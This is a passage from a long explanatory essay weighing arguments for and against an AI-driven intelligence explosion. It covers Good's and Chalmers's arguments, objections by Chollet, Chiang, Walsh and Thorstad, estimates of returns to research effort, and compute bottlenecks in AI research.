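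The thesis concerns whether the ability to design is proportional to intelligence. The evidence against it is indirect because it tests whether intelligence is proportional to hardware. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* notes that the best circuits held 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains, though the chess example is weaker because chess ratings are logarithmic.

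Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries and regretted that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, on which the prospect of a full singularity may largely depend. He also repeated a parody that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley had suggested. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow.

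The parody has the same form as Good's argument, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion. Like Felten's counterexample, it shows that an intelligence explosion doesn't "unquestionably" follow, as Good claimed. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains may limit the gains. AI designers can change the size and structure of the system they are teaching, so the loop might work better for AI, though this doesn't establish how well.

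### Intelligence as a single quantity

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes and answers it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet denies that there is any general intelligence to increase. The "no free lunch" theorem states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems, and Chollet concludes that intelligence exists only relative to particular problems. In his example, an octopus is good at being an octopus, but a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days.

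The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It averages over every conceivable world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future. In a world with regularities, some methods are more general than others, as Yudkowsky illustrates with a biased coin. A program that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. A program that estimates the chance from the flips so far does about as well after a couple of hundred flips, and it works for a coin with any bias. A person can also notice when heads and tails alternate, which makes the person's method more general than either program. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that is more general still.

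Chollet is right that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but MIRI points out in its reply that "some" might mean three days rather than three decades. His point therefore weakens the idea that a brain could become arbitrarily clever in isolation, but leaves open how much the need for experience would slow an AI down.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related objection in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (*New Yorker*, March 2021), where he criticized the habit of treating intelligence as one number, like an IQ. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, an online rebuttal, agrees that intelligence isn't one number but replies that very few AI researchers think it is. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide what numbers to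 assign to the ranks.

On some measures of intelligence, a machine working alone cannot design a more intelligent one. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks machines by the "computable ordinals" they know (roughly, ever larger infinite numbers that a program can describe). Suppose a designer knows its creation's code and also knows that everything the creation knows in mathematics is true. The designer can then describe an ordinal larger than any its creation knows, so the creation must rank lower. Two machines might together design a more intelligent one if each kept part of the code secret from the other. The proof doesn't apply to AI companies, because they have no guarantee that what their models believe is true. It is better evidence that the answer depends on how intelligence is measured than that real AI has such a limit.

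Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't need a general scale of intelligence. It uses two capacities instead, G and H. G is any ability that helps a system create systems with more of the same ability, and H is an ability people care about that rises along with G. Programming could serve as G. For AI, the natural choice is skill at AI research, and a machine could have a lot of that without being good at diplomacy or cooking. The objection that intelligence is many things therefore damages Good's premise, which concerns all intellectual activities, but not a self-improvement loop based on research skill.

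G could explode without other abilities improving much. Ord argues that even with unlimited computing power, models that learn from tasks with checkable answers might stall on work that nobody has a clear way to grade. Chalmers suspects that enough other abilities would rise with G to make the explosion interesting, partly because a better designer could build specialized systems for whatever it was bad at, but he calls this an open question.

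### One machine against a civilisation

Turing's computer is an awkward example for Chalmers, since Turing inherited centuries of mathematics. Chollet's central claim is that people owe most of their ability to their civilisation. He notes that children who grow up without human company don't acquire language, and that people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, with no writing and a few thousand words, would have had little to work with. Chollet argues that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI will be no more able than any person to create something greater than itself. The essay *Until Its Time Comes* summarizes a similar view held by Chiang, that recursive self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole and not in individuals.

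Good's argument doesn't show that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Such a machine would surpass any person, however clever, but thousands of people would have designed it, using tools made by many thousands more. It could be better at design than any one of them but worse than all of them working together.

The gap is fairly easy to close, because many copies of an AI can work at once. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay from the early years of ChatGPT, estimates that a leading company with human-level AI could run about 140,000 artificial researchers. Because they would work around the clock and communicate quickly, they might do the work of a million people, compared with the roughly 10,000 people then contributing to such a project. These figures are rough, but Chan and colleagues' later estimate was even higher. The copies could also learn from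 what civilisation has written down. Designers can build in whatever intelligence turns out to need, as Chalmers replied to critics who stressed bodies and culture.

Running many copies of an AI may not be enough for intelligence to build on itself. MIRI's reply describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this to show how badly people pool their thinking. Copies of an AI could also have this problem. Faster communication should help them, but a million instances of one model may all make the same mistakes.

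The argument from high IQs is weaker. The mathematician John von Neumann did not have a brain a hundred times the usual size, so his career doesn't show what such a brain could do. Likewise, the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that people can't. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so the program could practise without interacting with the outside world. Its success refutes the claim that a single system can never match a civilisation's knowledge, but it doesn't show that research is as easy to practise as Go.

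### Speed

Walsh's first argument is that speed is not intelligence. A dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* quotes Chiang's version of the argument, about a program as capable as an average programmer. Chiang says that running it for a year on a computer a hundred times as fast would be like locking an average person in a room for a century with a programming task.

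Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. That may be true, but nobody can check. A better reply is that the self-improvement loop begins with systems that can already do some research, unlike the dog, so speeding them up produces more research. Chiang's programmer also works alone, whereas a company could run many copies of an AI system and have them test and build on each other's code.

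In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) also distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. But Chalmers notes that the line is hard to draw. A being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years with hundreds of geniuses would be far beyond us, even if none of its individual thoughts were beyond a genius. So Walsh's dog example refutes the idea that faster chips automatically produce cleverer machines, but it barely counts against an explosion of research.

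### Doing a task and improving at it

Walsh also asks why the human level should be a tipping point. He notes that Copernicus and Darwin taught people they were less special than they had thought, and argues that assuming we are clever enough to start runaway self-improvement begs the question. Yampolskiy replies that human thought, given unlimited time and memory, may be equivalent to a universal computer, which can run any program. But a laptop with unlimited time and memory would be one too, so universality can't be what makes the human level special.

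The human level matters because people currently do the research. Once machines can do the same work, the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of trained people. AI reaches this level at different times for different tasks, so Walsh's objection weakens the idea of a single threshold. It doesn't affect Good's premise, because Good defines his machine as far above the human level.

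Walsh puts more weight on the difference between being intelligent at a task and being able to improve one's intelligence at it. Neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but this had not helped them improve their learning algorithms, which people had improved with difficulty. People also find it easier to learn a skill than to become better learners, and average IQ has risen only slowly over the past century.

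This objection fails against Good's argument on a technicality, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at AI research. It is a more serious objection to Chalmers's second premise, that people will soon be able to extend whatever method produces human-level AI. Yampolskiy calls it probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, because whether a superintelligent system could find further improvements remains speculative.

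Walsh's factual claim is now out of date, though. Ord lists AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the main calculation inside a neural network). Machines can evidently help improve machine learning, and the dispute is now about how much.

Chiang sees no reason to believe that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350, as believers in the singularity suppose. Nobody with a very high IQ has found a way to raise other people's. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* suggests raising IQ from 300 to 301 instead, and repeating such a step fifty times. But that assumes the fiftieth step is no harder than the first, which Chiang doubts.

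The same rebuttal contains a better answer to Chiang. Nobody can attach a second brain to a student, but engineers can make a neural network more capable by giving it more computing power, even if they don't understand the finished network. They can also test changes by retraining it. Chiang's example shows that intelligence doesn't automatically give its owner the power to create more of it, but it is weak evidence about machines, which are much easier to alter than people.

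Chiang also compares self-improving AI to compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers often use one version of a compiler to build the next. A compiler can make its successor run faster, but it can't come up with ideas for a better compiler, so people have to supply them. The comparison fails for AI only to the extent that AI could come up with such ideas itself.

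### Limits

A machine that is good at improving itself could still reach a limit. Walsh mentions physical limits, such as the speed of light, and mathematical ones. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, and for others the work grows faster than any exponential increase in computing power could handle. Yampolskiy replies that superintelligence doesn't require solving them, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit of intelligence, with humans.

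These replies deal with the most distant limits, but there may be closer ones. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing power, and that training data leaves out much that people know but never write down. An intelligence explosion could stop at one of these closer limits. Good's premise could still hold if that limit were far above human intelligence, but not if it were just above the first machine.

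### Loops that never ran away

Finally, Chollet argues that self-improving systems are everywhere and none of them has exploded. Better robots make better robots, and larger empires can conquer more territory. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a numerical example of why such loops can fail to run away. A company that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3 percent more efficient. It saves only $300,000 a year, which is too little to keep the loop going, and needs more than 16 years to recover the cost of the research.

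Chollet goes further and claims that bottlenecks and diminishing returns prevent such systems from achieving even exponential growth. MIRI's reply points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially as people found ways around one shortage after another. That refutes the general claim, but not Chollet's main example, which is science.

Chollet's *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) argues that science progresses at a steady, linear pace even though the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century. Its evidence for the steady pace is mostly an impression that physics advanced no more from 1940 to 1990 than in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades but blames human bureaucracies, also without much evidence.

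To explain the pattern, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 units of effort, and make the most valuable discoveries they can with it. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet reads this as an exponential decline and applies the same decline to a self-improving AI. If each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the last, the total is finite, so the AI's progress fades towards zero.

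But the simulated decline isn't exponential. The second researcher contributes 61 percent less than the first, while the third contributes only 21 percent less than the second. In this setup, the total value found grows roughly with the square root of the total effort until researchers have found about two-thirds of all the value available. An AI whose rate of work was proportional to what it had already found would make steady, linear progress up to that point.

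Chollet also concedes that an AI with exponentially growing computing resources could make linear progress, and could do better if the resources grew fast enough. The number of scientists grew tenfold in fifty years, doubling about every 15 years. The history of science shows how much progress came with that rate of growth, but not what would happen if the research workforce doubled every year.

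## Whether each improvement is harder than the last

Chollet judged the pace of physics largely by impression. Researchers can also roughly measure whether improvements get harder to find by comparing a field's achievements with the effort they took.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected it by 2045 because of a "Law of Accelerating Returns". This law holds that technologies improve exponentially and that the growth rate itself rises, so the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the old pace. Allen and Greaves countered that there is a "complexity brake", in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). In brain science, they wrote, "the more we learn,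 the more we realize there is to know", and scientists keep having to revise their understanding. They expected the brake to ease one day, because a brain is finite, but not in the foreseeable future.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that every route to the software is too slow to succeed by 2045. The routes are understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts points out that the evidence about pace was only qualitative. Knowing that progress is slow and that much remains to be done doesn't settle whether a field will reach its goal by a given date.

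Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but the point applies better to neural networks. Engineers train them without a detailed theory of the brain, or even of the finished network, so the difficulty of neuroscience has not held AI back much. AI research itself could still get harder if every improvement uses up one of the easier ideas.

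### Counting the researchers

The standard evidence that new ideas get harder to find comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year. The paper measures the number of researchers as the number of highly educated workers that research spending could have hired at their average wage.

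Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of about 35 percent a year, which they treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period research effort grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, or by 6.8 percent a year. The size of the fall depends on which research spending is included. It is eightfold using the narrowest industry-wide measure, 26-fold using a broader one, and about 350-fold for Intel alone, which was a tiny part of the industry in 1971.

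Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in almost every case they studied. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85 percent of the firms in a large sample. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort has grown by a factor of 23.

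Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* commentary on the paper objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the next doubling had to raise that to 64 million, so it is hardly surprising that it took more people than the first. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

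The baseline matters once AI supplies the researchers, because the research workforce then grows along with the technology. The important quantity is r, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the chip record, effort doubled about every ten years and density every two, so r was about 5. On the Intel-only count, r was still about 2.6. If chips had done their own research, with a workforce proportional to their density, each doubling of the workforce would have led to about five more doublings. Progress would have accelerated even though research productivity fell.

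For the US economy as a whole, research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, considerably faster than the economy's efficiency, so r was below 1. Yet research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year, more slowly than in chips. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore a poor guide to whether a feedback loop would run away. When a technology improves at a steady rate, the fall mostly reflects how fast its research workforce expanded.

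An r of 5 is probably too high for the chip industry. Eth and Davidson (2025) acknowledge in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that chips also improved through factory experience and economies of scale, and that much of the growing research budget paid for costlier experiments rather than more labour. They estimate r at about 7 for computing hardware historically, and about 5 for graphics chips, the kind used for AI, from 2006 to 2022.

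### Thorstad's case against the singularity

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes diminishing returns part of a wider case. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is coherent and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejects the assumption that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Even exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

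Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect such growth. Few things grow this way for long, so the hypothesis starts with a low probability, and a few suggestive considerations can't raise it much. He gives the example of a well-known 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population records and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population in 2026 was a little over eight billion.

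This is a fair demand of the hypothesis he defines, which requires growth through many orders of magnitude. It is a weaker objection to the explosion that Chan and colleagues describe, in which years of progress happen in months. A forecast that progress will continue at its usual pace after the research workforce has grown a thousandfold also has no precedent.

In his central argument, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators, compared with less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that clever machines would face the same decline because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a mild decline would become severe when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement.

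The best reply is that in a self-improvement loop the researchers improve too, so research input grows. Thorstad himself notes that diminishing research productivity is a claim about what a fixed amount of input achieves, and the history of chips shows that input can grow much faster than the difficulty. The increasing difficulty of finding improvements therefore shows that r is finite, but an explosion fizzles only if r is below 1.

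Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's running time but not the rest, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits apply more to hardware than to software, which may still have a lot of room to improve. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs of early 2025 already used close to 10²⁶. If the brain estimate is roughly right, much more efficient learning is possible. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, a range that mainly reflects how little is known about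 those limits.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the hardware behind it, as the results in chess and weather prediction suggest. He adds that scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as developers add compute and data, also show less than proportional gains. This is evidence against machines becoming millions of times as intelligent, but weaker evidence against an explosion of research labour, which needs more AI researchers but not cleverer ones.

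### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by pointing to the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas had not been used up, can't show that returns will hold up through a long series of improvements. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These objections succeed and leave the thesis with very little support.

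The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more detailed argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines the speed of improvement as "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving AI, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement requires. Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but modest. Engineers could speed up the first simulated brain, train an AI on the whole Library of Congress or buy more hardware, but these gains need not add up to superintelligence. Thorstad thinks other reasons, such as the possibility that a single software insight would be enough, only restate the hope that recalcitrance will be low.

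Bostrom's mathematical case uses past progress to estimate recalcitrance, his term for how hard a system is to improve. If capability doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, recalcitrance must have halved each time capability doubled. Once AI supplies the effort, growth becomes hyperbolic, and in Bostrom's example capability reaches infinity after 18 months. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since sustaining Moore's law took an 18-fold increase in effort, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

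He is right about the effort but, for chips, wrong about recalcitrance. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement, whereas the 18-fold rise is in the effort per doubling. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip and the number engineers added each year both grew about three-million-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Correcting Bostrom's assumption lowers the exponent p in the growth equation from 2 to about 1.8, which still produces a singularity, so the objection to Bostrom depends on the claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

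### Estimates for software

For AI, the most important value of r is the one for software. To estimate it, researchers pick a level of performance, such as a given accuracy at recognizing images, and record how much computing power the best program needed to reach it each year. Each halving of that amount counts as one doubling of software efficiency. They then estimate how much total research effort grew over the same years, usually from the number of people publishing in the field, and compare that growth with the growth in efficiency.

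*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey from Epoch AI, did this for several fields. The central estimates below are as Eth and Davidson report them:

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
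| Satisfiability solvers (logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1. The exception is chess, which has the best data. Satisfiability solvers are the only case where the whole range is above 1. Computer vision is probably the best guide to modern AI, because the chess programs, satisfiability solvers and linear programming mostly don't use large neural networks, and the reinforcement learning estimate is about how much data a program needs rather than how much computing power.

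Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They start from the computer vision result and a rough comparison for algorithms in general, whose median efficiency rose by 28 percent a year while the number of programmers rose by about 7 percent. They then revise upwards because techniques that companies apply after the main phase of training might double r, and new abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. These adjustments are judgements, justified only if the research effort behind the additional gains grew no faster than the effort already counted.

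Eth and Davidson suppose that software takes a month to double just after AI has taken over the research. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the next three take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so progress slows. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which may be comparable to the total annual gain from software and hardware in the mid-2020s.

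### Provably hard problems

The high estimate for satisfiability solvers also bears on an argument from computational complexity, the study of how much computation it takes to solve different problems. A satisfiability solver looks for a combination of true and false values that meets a list of conditions. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproved.

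Designing circuits and managing a computer's memory involve problems at least this hard, such as finding the shortest route through a set of points. If finding the best design for a system of n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling the computing power lets the designer handle only one more part. An AI that had to solve such problems to design each successor would get returns that grew only with the logarithm of its power, as in Felten's counterexample.

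But these results concern finding the best answer in the worst case, whereas a designer needs a good answer in the cases that come up. For some problems even a good approximation is hard to guarantee, yet programs often find one in practice. Finding the best weights for a neural network is NP-hard in general, but companies routinely train useful networks without finding them. Satisfiability solvers improved rapidly although their problem is NP-complete, with an estimated r more than four times that of chess. Complexity theory is a stronger objection where designs are already close to the best possible, because further progress would then need nearly exact solutions.

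### Why the estimates are weak

The evidence for r is weaker than the number of estimates suggests. Davidson and Houlden note that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on Epoch AI's survey, *Estimating Idea Production*, so the two can't confirm each other. Even for chess, where the data show a statistically significant link between effort and progress, *Estimating Idea Production* describes the evidence as weak. People may put more effort into a field because it is advancing, and the data give no way to correct for this. The survey also found that dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of effort probably overstates the returns for chess substantially. The figures of 4 for algorithms in general and 5 for chips both come from this kind of division.

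*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a later Epoch AI analysis by Ho and Whitfill, describes further problems. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. But counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. The measure of progress for language models is also weak, because it is only an average growth rate over the whole period. And the growth model was made for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, so nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years.

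Compute is the most serious complication because it grew at the same time as the workforce. Ho and Whitfill made another estimate from OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training software across the field grew about threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, as its estimated share of costs suggests, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, very close to the threshold.

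That value assumes compute keeps growing. If compute stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 26 percent with the same weighting, and r falls to a third of its value. This correction puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, and would turn Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 into roughly 0.3 to 1.3. Eth and Davidson had anticipated this objection, arguing that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. How much this helps depends on how large the experiments have to be.

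Research on where algorithmic progress comes from suggests that experiments on new algorithms may have to be large. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and surveyed others, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute.

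Such scale-dependent gains distort the estimates of r. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a small training run by a factor of 10, and for a run a thousand times as large by a factor of 100. A company that adopts the method and then scales up will record a further tenfold gain in efficiency without discovering anything new. An estimate of r would count that gain as a product of research, although it came from the extra compute and would not have happened on a fixed stock of chips.

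The net effect on r is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some earlier analyses used figures for software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. Scale-dependence makes it look less likely. Better training data may also account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress, which Ho and Whitfill think would also make an explosion less likely. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. This would separate the contributions of compute and labour, which is very hard to do with historical records because both grew together.

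## Limits set by computing power, experiments and time

The estimates of r treat research effort as one quantity. If AI takes over the research, inputs such as labour and computing power could grow at very different rates. Within a few years, a laboratory might have a thousand times as much labour but only slightly more chips for running experiments.

### A faster part and a slower whole

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six for writing code and four for running experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 0.6 weeks but the experiments still take four, so the whole project goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would last four weeks, so it can never go more than 2.5 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times faster.

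Most of the benefit of faster coding comes from the first tenfold increase. Making coding a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.5 times. Extending automation to more of the work helps much more. If AI could speed up 95 percent of the work without limit, the overall speed-up would be capped at 20 times, and at 99 percent the cap would be 100 times.

The example assumes that every project needs the same experiments. But a laboratory with abundant labour might use some of it to design an experiment that needs a tenth of the computing power. How much computing power a laboratory can save this way depends on how well labour can replace it.

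### Whether labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits research output. When σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, just as each car needs one steering wheel.

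The usual formula combines compute K and labour L into total research input F:

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ·L^(1−γ). With compute fixed and γ at one half, adding labour multiplies the speed of research as follows, before counting the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
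|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2.5 | 4.6 | 323 | 315,000 | no ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue that compute would soon stop a software explosion. They cited an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the same figure held for AI research, adding more or smarter AI researchers could never make it even six times as fast. Other estimates from the wider economy imply maximum speedups of between 2 and 100 times.

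Forethought objects that such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. This is a serious problem, because doubling labour raises output by 38 percent if σ is 0.71 and by 41 percent if σ is 1. That difference would be hard to detect in factory data, even though there is a ceiling of six in the first case and no ceiling in the second.

### Evidence from four laboratories

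Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. They began by putting the formula into Jones's growth model to find out under what conditions improvements in software alone would cause runaway growth, with the stock of chips fixed.

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that λ exceed β. If σ is 1, λ is first multiplied by labour's weight, the correction that pushed Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r below the threshold. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. A fixed staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. In their model, therefore, a software explosion is plausible only if compute and labour are not complements.

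Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, average wages, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. They then looked at how far companies had shifted from staff to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

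One version of the model uses raw research compute and gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so it replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. It gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

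The two results differ because they depend on different prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size became more expensive. Companies were therefore buying more compute as its price fell if research needs only raw compute, or keeping up their purchases of experiments as the price rose if research needs experiments that grow with the largest runs.

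The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. The first has somewhat better data behind it. But if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs wouldn't change the estimate of σ, which instead fell from 2.58 to about zero. This is evidence against the first version, but the second could also be wrong. Much of the variation in the data also comes from companies scaling up their training over time, so the effect of prices is hard to isolate.

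Several of the inputs are rough as well. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest input is research compute. Whitfill and Wu used one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on Whitfill and Wu's results if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed over the decade, both of their estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier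 experiments never changed.

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar under every check, which is true of the second version but less so of the first. When they restricted the data to 2020 onwards, the first estimate fell to 1.49, with a margin of error that included 1. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Both also helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

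### Smaller and better experiments

Eth and Davidson answered the compute objection by arguing that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so research input doubles whatever the value of σ. Forethought thinks this defeats the original argument, which assumed that one essential input stays fixed.

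The reply fails if experiments have to be run at close to the scale of the most capable models. Better algorithms make those models more capable too, so experiments that keep pace with them use as large a share of the company's chips as before. A laboratory could temporarily stop making its best models more capable and work on making them cheaper. That might still produce the explosion of labour that Ord described, with more AI researchers who are no more capable than before.

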